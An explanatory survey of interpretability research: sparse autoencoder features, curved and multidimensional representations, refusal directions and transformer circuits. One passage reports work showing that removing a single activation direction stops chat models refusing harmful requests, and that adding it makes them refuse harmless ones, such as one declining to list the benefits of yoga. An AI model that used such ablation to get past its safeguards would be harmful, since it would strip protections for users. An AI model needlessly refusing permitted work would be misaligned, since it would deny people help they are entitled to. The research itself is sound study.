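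Bricken and colleagues returned to a one-layer model, the simplest language model that they could not yet explain. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from its MLP, which had 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they concentrated on one with 4,096. They had tried more powerful methods of dictionary learning, but worried that these might recover features that the network itself could not use. In the triangle, for instance, when two features are active with strength 1, a method that assumes at most two active features can recover both strengths, while a simple ReLU readout gives 0.5 for each. An autoencoder is about as powerful as an MLP, so it is less likely to recover more than the network can.

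One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training text was in Arabic script, but Arabic script made up 81 percent of the tokens that activated the latent and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. When the researchers fixed the latent at a high value, the model wrote Arabic script after a list of numbers. No neuron responded in the same way. The most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction had a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons.

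They had picked that example because it was easy to check, so they also took a broader sample. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, not only the strongest. On a scale where anything above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The study was small, with a single rater from the team, but the gap was large, and an automated test on many more latents gave a consistent result.

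The team also ran a control that earlier work on neurons had often lacked. They randomly shuffled the language model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. The richer latents from the real model therefore reflect something the model had learned, beyond patterns in the text.

Replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions showed how much the dictionary left out. The replacement increased the model's loss by 21 percent as much as removing the MLP would have, so the autoencoder recovered 79 percent of the MLP's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5 percent.

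Larger dictionaries produced narrower latents. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encoded ordinary text. The team had not thought to look for that last distinction, which supports using a method that needs no labels. But one of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues accepted that the penalty might be responsible, but thought it likely that the model does partly represent such combinations, because this helps it predict more precisely which nouns will follow "the" in a physics text.

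### Thirty-four million latents

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals.

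Some latents were highly abstract. One responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team raised its activation well above the normal range, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they made it strongly negative, the model responded to buggy code with the output that the corrected code would have produced. Another latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the team set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

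These tests cover both what activates a latent and what the latent does, which research on selective neurons had often treated separately. Templeton and colleagues chose the examples for clarity, but they also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and the latents were again easier to interpret. Most of the latents they checked did not closely match any single earlier neuron. For 82 percent of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3.

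Templeton and colleagues also made a few of the comparisons with other directions that Leavitt and Morcos had asked for. They took the examples they had used to find a latent and subtracted the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, most of which also failed to steer the model. The comparison was uneven, because each direction came from a handful of examples and the autoencoder had learned from a vast dataset. In the April *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic reported a more controlled test on a four-layer model. Removing or doubling a latent's activation affected the model's predictions more than other changes of the same size, though the team called the results preliminary.

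The dictionaries were far from complete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary of about a billion working latents. They thought finding every feature in every layer this way would take more computing power than training Sonnet had.

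### How the autoencoder's output became the feature

The meaning of "feature" changed in small steps across these papers. In 2022, a feature was a property of the input, which the network represented by a direction. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used the word for the direction itself. They supposed that all directions are made from some basic set of meaningful ones, and wrote, "We call these directions features." They then defined a feature's activation as the output of the autoencoder's encoder. They often wrote "learned features" for what the autoencoder found and kept "true features" for what the model actually uses. Anthropic's short public summary, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), said that there are better units of analysis than neurons, "called features". In 2024, Templeton and colleagues wrote of the autoencoder's hidden layer, "We refer to the units of this high-dimensional layer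 as 'features.'"

"Feature" now had an operational definition, which it had lacked in 2022. Anyone could train an autoencoder and list its units as features. But the older meaning, in which features belong to the model itself, remained in use, sometimes on neighbouring pages. Templeton and colleagues found no features for some London boroughs and concluded that Sonnet contains many more features than they had found. That conclusion makes sense only under the older meaning, because the experimenter chooses how many units an autoencoder has.

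About 65 percent of the units in the largest dictionary, or nearly 22 million, were "dead features", meaning they were not active once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Under the 2022 definition, a feature is something in the input that is worth representing in a network, so a unit that responds to nothing would not be a feature. Some researchers later renamed the units "latents" to distinguish them from features in the 2022 sense.

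### Loss as a measure of progress

If a feature is defined by a trained tool, researchers need a way to tell whether the tool was trained well. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score but did not find one, and they described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. An approach based on information theory gave results that did not match their own judgement of which latents made sense. They instead read through latents, checked how often each was active, measured the error in the rebuilt activations, and tested the method on toy models where they knew the answer.

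The same paper predicted that much of the field's agenda would depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", in which leading AI companies have expertise. This version of the problem suited a company with large computers and experienced engineers, which is a reason for the direction of research that has little to do with the word "feature".

One fairly clear test of whether a true set of features exists was to enlarge the dictionary and measure the error. If a network had exactly 200 features, the error should fall quickly as the dictionary grows to 200 entries and then level off. The January *Circuits Updates* report that Anthropic's team looked for such an "elbow" in small networks that classify handwritten digits and did not find one. The team did find latents that made sense, often one for each way of drawing a digit, but these could also have been clusters of similar pictures.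 They left open whether features are real units or "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

By April 2024, the team was judging changes to its training method mainly by the loss. It was generally interested in any change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1 percent, and wrote that this work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". It also measured how the loss fell with larger dictionaries and longer training. Templeton and colleagues used such scaling laws to decide how long to train the dictionary with 34 million latents. They wrote that the loss was a proxy for interpretability, their actual goal, and that nobody knew the right balance between its two terms.

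They had also tried a different penalty to reduce shrinkage. The numerical scores improved, but the latents became harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

Templeton and colleagues could not tell from a falling loss whether features are single directions. They considered it "quite plausible" that some features have several dimensions, a possibility that Elhage and colleagues had discussed in an appendix in 2022. A sparse autoencoder gives each latent one direction and one strength. If a network represented the days of the week as points around a ring, the loss could keep falling as the autoencoder covered the ring with more and more latents.

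## Tests of the idea that one feature is one direction, 2024 to 2026

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger open model, arrange the days of the week in a ring. They also found rings for the months of the year, and argued that each ring is a single feature with two dimensions. This conflicted with the linear representation hypothesis as most researchers then stated it, which gave each feature one direction.

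### Seven days on a circle

Put Monday at angle zero and each later day a seventh of a turn further on. If d counts the days since Monday, a day's position on the circle is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

A network can work out what comes two days after Monday by rotating the point for Monday two sevenths of the way around a circle of weekdays, to Wednesday. The same rotation works for every starting day, including Saturday, which it moves past Sunday to Monday. The Clock algorithm, which some small networks learn for addition on a clock face, works in a similar way.

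A sparse autoencoder could describe the same activations with seven latents, one for each day, and rebuild them with little error. When the text mentions Tuesday, only the Tuesday latent is active. The order of the days is preserved only in the angles between the latents' directions. Someone looking only at which latents were active could swap the labels "Tuesday" and "Friday" without noticing anything odd, and would need a table of 49 separate results to explain how the model adds one to seven days to each weekday. A single direction does not capture the order either. Along the first axis of the circle, for example, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62.

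Two one-dimensional features can also share a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to distinguish them from a single two-dimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Their examples are latitude and longitude for independent parts, and dog breeds for parts that never occur together. The circle cannot be split in either way. A value of 0.62 on one axis leaves only two possible values on the other, so the axes are not independent.

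Real data never fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers scored how hard each candidate feature was to split. They grouped GPT-2's latents into 1,000 clusters with similar directions, and the clusters for days, months and years all ranked in the top 30. They could interpret few of the other high-scoring clusters and did not know why.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday problems right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar problems about months, the two models got 125 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, so having a circle is not enough to solve these problems. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation for the day's name to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much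 as replacing the word's whole activation in that layer.

### What "linear" means

Chris Olah replied in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He accepted that the 2022 definition had combined two claims: that each feature has only one dimension, and that features are linear, by which he meant that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling up. A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions for linearity if the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the strength. GPT-2's weekdays look roughly like this, because Engels and colleagues found that the ring widens or narrows along a further direction, which represents intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

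Olah thought it mattered far more whether features add and scale than whether each has only one dimension. If some features have several dimensions, most existing methods still work with small changes, but if features do not add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board". He also described a circular feature as infinitely many one-dimensional features, each a ray from the centre at a different angle. In a circle of the days of the week, a probe for Tuesday finds the Tuesday ray, so earlier probing results still stand.

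In his view, continuity would favour calling the collection one feature. He asked whether a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues report a result of this kind in Mistral 7B, where "very late on" a given day lies further towards the next day and "very early on" lies further towards the day before.

Under this narrower meaning, the weekday features still counted as linear, but it was also clearer what would count as evidence against the idea. For example, a network might use the size of an activation to represent something other than a feature's strength. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks that do this in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained GRUs, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a running state, to repeat up to nine random tokens.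 They expected the state to store the token at each position in its own set of directions. This failed to explain the smaller networks, so they tested whether each pair of neighbouring tokens had its own set of directions, which failed to explain the smallest.

Those networks turned out to store every position in the same directions at different sizes. Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The number 37 holds a 3 and a 7 on a single number line, and one cannot read off the 7 without first taking away the 30. Csordás and colleagues called these "onion representations" and tested them by swapping one stored token for another, with the change scaled to suit its position. The table gives the share of such edits that produced the right sequence:

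| What the edit assumes | 48 neurons | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same directions, different sizes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

This refutes the claim that networks always store features as directions. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, because the task was artificial and the larger GRUs had room for separate directions and used them.

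### Helices, curves and a map of the sky

By 2025 researchers were finding features that bend through more than two dimensions. They call these shapes manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word is partly convention and "partly hope", since real activations may not meet the mathematical definition.

The most detailed case is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit, although its input is tokens rather than an image of the page. A linear probe on the model's activations explained 98.5 percent of the variation in the number of characters so far in the line. That result alone does not show that the model keeps the count along one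 direction.

The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variation. In three of those dimensions, the curve resembles a helix. A helix climbs steadily along its axis, so height alone predicts position along the curve well but doesn't capture the turns. The turns help the model keep neighbouring counts apart in a small space. A single line would crowd them together, and 150 separate directions would take up too much room. Attention heads also rotate the curve for the count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full.

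Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions and found that the model got worse at predicting line breaks and at little else. Their dictionary had ten latents for the same curve, with about two active at a time. They accept both descriptions but say that splitting a model into so many small pieces makes the interpretation more complex, which they call a "complexity tax".

If a feature is curved, steering a model in a straight line should go wrong in a predictable way. For example, Monday and Thursday are nearly opposite each other on the weekday circle, so the point halfway between them lies near the centre, where there is no day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day to another, both along the curve and in a straight line. The model's answer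 passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the straight line, an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any day.

They also measured how well distances between activations predicted distances between the model's answers:

| Concept | Correlation, measured along the curve | Correlation, measured in a straight line |
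|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The steering comparison slightly favored the curved path. Wurgaft and colleagues drew each curve through the average activation for every value of the concept, but used only the two end values for the straight path. The curve was therefore bound to pass near the activations for real days. Even so, the result explains why adding a steering vector often produces odd text.

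Some of the newer shapes are more elaborate. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in models with around 100 billion parameters and found one in most of them. When they predicted the positions of held-out objects from the activations, the median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees. The map was rough, but they checked that it was not a side effect of some flat representation. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a case that is harder to fit to Olah's narrower definition. The model used curves to represent both the mean and the spread of a distribution, but adding their separate effects did not give the right activation for a new combination of mean and spread. The direction a probe needed also rotated as the mean changed.

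All of these studies except the first started with a concept that has a known order or layout and looked for a matching shape, so they can't be used to estimate what share of a model's features are curved. Bhalla and colleagues' method needs no labels. It identifies groups of latents that are active together more or less often than chance would predict, and it found known curves as well as some new ones.

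### The refusal direction

While some researchers were starting to describe features as curves rather than lines, a single direction for refusal became widely known. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found such a direction in each model. Removing it stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

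"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" is a stronger claim than the experiment could establish. Arditi and colleagues compared a set of candidate directions and kept the most effective one, so they would have ended up with a single direction even if several others had worked. They called the paper an existence proof. They named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

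Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more directions and found cones of them. A cone here contains every combination of a few basic directions that uses no negative amounts. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.8, −0.6). They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the effect weakened as they added dimensions.

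Two directions can belong to the same mechanism even if they are at right angles. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between are not linear. They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met it, and removing them together affected refusal more than removing only one. A search for directions that affect refusal could also find some that the model hardly uses. The researchers checked this for one direction and found that changing only the prompt could weaken it, so ordinary input can at least affect it.

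In 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. This bears on what the original direction meant, because a model can apparently still represent a request as harmful after its refusal has been suppressed.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for instance because a question is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model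 phrased its refusal.

This sameness comes partly from the measure, because a score that records only whether the model refused cannot distinguish between kinds of control. But when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on grounds of harm largely disappeared, while the model still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that both results arise because the different kinds of refusal share a core of latents and each kind adds some of its own.

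### Do the latents correspond to real units?

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders as a working tool, and this use does not require the latents to be the network's true parts. Other researchers tested whether the latents are in fact its true parts.

One problem follows from the loss function alone, because the penalty on activity favours merging directions that are active together, for example into a single latent for "the" in physics texts. Suppose a network has one direction for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". An autoencoder can lower its penalty by tilting the "short" latent towards the "s" direction, so that the "s" latent stays silent on "short" but still activates on words such as "sun" and "sea".

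In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues found that latents in autoencoders trained on language models can fail to activate on some words they appear to cover, which they called "feature absorption". These omissions are hard to notice because researchers usually label a latent by reading the text that activates it, and the missing words do not appear there. They matter most when someone wants to use a latent as an alarm, since it could fail on particular cases for no visible reason.

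Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders could yield a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They first moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned, and found that the latents could often be split into parts resembling the latents of a smaller autoencoder. A large autoencoder therefore contains features that a small one misses, along with compounds of features that the small one already had. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whatever size suits the task, or looking for the units some other way.

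Paulo and Belrose's test with different random starts supports the same conclusion, since most latents had no close match in a second run. If the latents were the model's own parts, two runs on the same data should produce mostly the same ones.

Bhalla and colleagues defend autoencoders by arguing that if a concept lies on a curve, an autoencoder can cover the curve with latents in many equally good ways. Two training runs could then find almost entirely different latents that cover the same curve. This would also explain why steering with one latent is unreliable, since moving along a single latent's direction leaves the curve. In experiments with artificial data where the researchers knew the shapes, autoencoders captured them neatly only at the right level of sparsity, about four active latents per input. In real models, the researchers usually found a mix of partial coverings with many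 redundant latents.

If this explanation is right, groups of latents from two runs should span the same space, even where single latents do not match. Until someone checks this for a large share of a dictionary, curves remain one of several possible causes of the mismatch. Absorption could also cause some of it, if different runs absorb different words.

Random networks provide another test. Bricken and colleagues judged their shuffled model by reading its latents, many of which responded to a single token. At scale, researchers rely on automated scores, which measure how well a language model can predict where a latent will be active from a description the model wrote. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which such scores were high even for random structure. The two results are compatible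 because a latent that responds to one token is easy to describe. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

### Latents against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders could be useful even if their latents were not true units, and in 2025 several teams tested whether latents were better than older methods at practical tasks. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and others compared probes built on latents with ordinary probes across 113 classification tasks, including some with few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for the latents. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on latents, especially for kinds of request missing from the training examples. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority afterwards.

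Steering has also proved less dependable than the first demonstrations suggested. Ronge and colleagues used open autoencoders for Llama 3.1 to repeat some of Anthropic's work. They could extract interpretable latents and steer with them, but the effect of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

In some cases an autoencoder did better than a probe. Engels and colleagues located the weekday circle in layer 8 of Mistral 7B in two ways, by training a probe for it directly and by fitting one in the plane that the autoencoder's latents had revealed. They scored each by how far it could shift the model's answer towards a chosen day, with lower scores being better. In layer 8, the directly trained probe did better, scoring −2.58 against −2.01. When they reused both in layer 6 without retraining, the directly trained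 probe had almost no effect, at 0.03, while the plane from the latents reached −2.32. This result covers only one circle in one model, but it suggests that the directly trained probe had fitted details specific to layer 8.

Probes also need someone to name the concept in advance. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaks with only probes and patching, partly to find out whether they needed a dictionary, and made little progress. They later realised that they had been training probes for quantities that the model does not represent separately, and they used the latents to find the right ones. DeepMind's comparison could not have shown this kind of advantage, because the researchers knew from the start what the probe should detect.

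Researchers in 2026 still use sparse autoencoders in broadly this way, to find things nobody thought to look for, and then check what they find by other means. Bhalla and colleagues mention debugging models already in use and searching for possible signs of disease in what a model of gene regulation has learned.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Csordás and colleagues used a distinction between two forms of the linear representation hypothesis that came from Lewis Smith, a researcher at DeepMind. The weak form is that networks represent some concepts as directions, and the strong form is that they represent all concepts that way. In 2024 Smith thought the evidence for the weak form was good, but he objected to what he called the "strong feature hypothesis", which combines the strong form with the assumption that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. If the strong feature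 hypothesis were true, a long enough list of features would describe a model completely, and researchers could check the model's safety by going through the list.

One of his objections is that a larger autoencoder can look more precise while describing the network less accurately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, one for each colour and shape. An autoencoder with nine latents can instead give each coloured shape its own latent, such as "red circle". Another objection concerns intermediate steps in a calculation. A program that repeats something ten times keeps a count that has no meaning in terms of the program's input or output. If a network contains anything similar, nobody will identify it by reading the text that activates it.

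His deepest objection, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead. The preference is real and has causes, but the reasons are not written in any part of the program. A goal could likewise exist in a model as the combined result of many small habits, and it would not appear on any list of features.

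Smith conceded that perhaps no researcher would defend the full hypothesis if asked, but reasoning that depends on something close to it is easy to find. In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah noted that Claude knows about small coffee shops in San Francisco, while a dictionary with 13 million working latents had entries for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. He inferred that there were probably at least a hundred times more features to find, and compared the missing ones to dark matter. This inference works only if a model needs a separate feature for each thing it knows.

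The hypothesis is hard to test because its defenders can always say that a puzzling direction represents a concept people have no word for. Smith responded by looking for structures that have a clear role in an algorithm but that separate directions describe badly. The weekday circle is one such structure, at least for testing the version of the hypothesis in which every feature has a single dimension.

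### Latents, and lists of what "feature" means

DeepMind's team also changed its vocabulary in 2024. A short note, *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, separates three uses of the word: a property of the input, such as being in English; the pattern of activity that represents that property in a network; and an entry in the dictionary of a tool such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The team wrote that using one word for all three was at worst "begging the question", because it assumes that the tool's entries are the network's representations. The team kept "feature" for the first two and called the third an "SAE latent", starting with the report on Gemma Scope, its public collection of autoencoders.

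The early 2026 forum post about red and blue cubes and eggs lists different meanings of "feature". For some researchers, features are the basic parts of the algorithm that a network runs. The post argues that in practice, most people mean a noticeable property of the input that the network represents and that one can manipulate with sensible results. Much theoretical work, including the 2022 experiments on superposition, takes the features as given.

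The post places these on a spectrum. At one end, a feature represents a single memorised example. In the middle, it represents a class of inputs that the network treats alike, such as red cubes. At the other end, it is a true variable in the computation, such as colour. As an autoencoder grows, its latents might go from representing colour and shape, to the four kinds of object, to individual pictures. The post does not count the first two kinds of feature as failures. Software testers routinely divide inputs into classes and test one input from each, and a model may have no better way to store a celebrity's birthday than to memorise it.

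The post also warns that researchers have identified true variables only in toy networks, and with difficulty even there. Its author helped to explain how a small network does addition on a clock face and first thought that one layer multiplied two numbers. He later suggested that it did so by approximating two squares and subtracting them, since

$$\frac{(x+y)^2}{4}-\frac{(x-y)^2}{4}=xy$$

A further study found that the layer was approximating an integral. The network had not changed between these explanations.

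Joshi and colleagues instead define a feature as any subspace of a network's representations, with one dimension or many. The definition doesn't require the subspace to mean anything, so researchers have to test that separately by experiment. It covers the circular representation of the days of the week, but also a huge number of subspaces of no interest to researchers.

The new word "latent" seems to have had a limited effect. Leask and colleagues used it, and it suits their question of whether the entries are features, which would sound odd if the entries were already called features. But Bricken and colleagues had asked something similar in 2023 by writing "learned features" and "true features". Much of the work on curves came from Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, and Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, who all went on calling the entries features.

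### Which tests could have come earlier

The weekday experiment that Engels and colleagues published in May 2024 could hardly have been done much earlier in the same form. Researchers had found circles in small networks trained on clock arithmetic by 2022, and they could have plotted the weekdays in an older language model at any time. But to show that a model calculated with the weekdays, they needed one that could do arithmetic with them. GPT-2 cannot, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B appeared only in late 2023 and April 2024.

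The refusal cones were reported eight months after the single refusal direction, so that finding was not delayed much. The onion networks are a better candidate for a delayed finding. GRUs date from 2014 and repeating nine tokens needs almost no computing power, so the networks could have been trained years earlier. Csordás and colleagues turned to sizes only after two hypotheses about directions had failed, which suggests that people expected directions and tried them first. However, ruling out every possible set of directions required a search method that researchers developed around 2023.

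The delay in testing autoencoders is the hardest to excuse on technical grounds. Absorption follows from a few lines of arithmetic on a loss function that was public in 2023. Linear probes were older than the autoencoders, and anyone with an open model and some labelled text could have compared the two in the first month. The test with random starts only required training the same autoencoder twice, but Paulo and Belrose did not publish theirs until 2025. By then Anthropic had trained a dictionary of 34 million latents. If "feature" means whatever the autoencoder finds, researchers have less reason to ask whether a second run would find the same ones. But the teams with the most computing power were busy making the method work on larger models, which would have delayed a second run whatever they called the results.

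## What counts as a circuit, 2021 to 2026

The meaning of "circuit" changed at least as often as the meaning of "feature". In 2020, a circuit was a group of neurons or directions in an image network, joined by the weights between adjacent layers. By 2025, it could be a graph of how a language model answers a single prompt, based on a substitute model that researchers had trained to imitate the original.

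### Paths through small transformers

In a transformer, every layer can use anything an earlier layer has added to the residual stream, so important connections can skip layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found a way to read such connections from the weights. They studied models with at most two attention layers and no MLPs, partly because they had "much less success" understanding MLPs.

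Since attention heads only add to the stream, one can multiply out the model's arithmetic and write its output as a sum of paths, each leading from the input tokens to the scores for the next token. In a model with one attention layer, one path skips the heads altogether. It can use only the current token, so it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path runs through one head, and its effect comes from two tables:

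$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E^{T}\,W_{QK}\,W_E \qquad\qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_U\,W_{OV}\,W_E$$

Here W_E turns tokens into vectors, W_U turns vectors into scores for the next token, and the other two matrices belong to the head. For every pair of tokens, the QK table gives how strongly the head draws on one when the other is the current token. The OV table gives how drawing on a given token changes the score of every possible next token. A circuit in this sense is a path through the model. Its tables are the same for any text, so researchers can find it without test prompts.

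With two attention layers, heads can work in sequence. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern, and named the second head in each pair an "induction head". Suppose the text is "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the model splits the surname into "Durs" and "ley":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "ley" now carries the information that "Durs" came before it.
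2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in the next layer searches for a position with that information and finds "ley".
3. The induction head raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

A year later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* called this first definition "a bit vague", because the team had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms" that tended to occur together. It used a test that also works in larger models. On repeated sequences of random tokens, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and raise that token's score.

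Later experiments mostly support the importance of induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while models of three sizes learned patterns in made-up token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way to do part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that training a simplified transformer moves its weights within only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head.

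### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The team worked mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They chose the task partly because a simple algorithm solves it: list the names, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

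"Interpretability in the Wild" (2022) defined a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. The nodes were whole attention heads, each at a particular token, and the edges were the influence of one head on another through the residual stream. The paper acknowledged that this definition was coarser than the 2020 one. The new definition also tied a circuit to a task, whereas a curve circuit in an image network was part of the network's general processing.

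They found the circuit with "path patching", a version of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, which has no right answer.
2. Take one head and replace only what it sends directly to the output with its value from the altered run.
3. Measure how far this lowers the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which averaged 3.56 in the intact model.
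4. Keep the heads with large effects, then repeat the procedure for the connections into those heads.

The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven groups, or 18 percent of the model's heads (1.1 percent counting each head separately at every token). Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name-mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. In Wang and colleagues' tests on names in general, the name movers put the right name among their top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

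Some of the other heads were unexpected. Induction heads helped to detect the repeated name, although they were known for predicting the next token. "Negative" name movers lowered the score of the right answer. When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5 percent, because other heads compensated. The researchers added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit.

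### Faithful, complete and minimal

A circuit can evidently perform a task and still omit parts the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore judged circuits by three criteria. F(C) is the average score difference when only circuit C works normally and every other head is fixed at its average over the altered prompts. M is the whole model, and ∖ means "without".

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone does about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
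- **Completeness:** the two still match after the same damage, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of nodes in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every node v matters in some situation, so there is a set K for which removing v as well makes a large difference between F(C∖K) and F(C∖(K∪{v})).

A toy network shows why faithfulness is not enough. It has two paths, A and B, and answers correctly if either one works. It scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so removing just one path doesn't change the score. A circuit containing only path A would therefore count as faithful, even though it leaves out B.

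| Candidate circuit | Score on its own | After removing the same path from circuit and network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Without A, the circuit scores 0 and the network 1 |
| B | 1 | Without B, the circuit scores 0 and the network 1 |
| A and B | 1 | The scores stay equal |

All three candidates are faithful, so faithfulness doesn't determine which one is "the" circuit. Only the last one is complete. It also counts as minimal, because once B is gone, removing A destroys the answer. But a researcher who wants only the smallest faithful circuit could equally well choose A alone or B alone.

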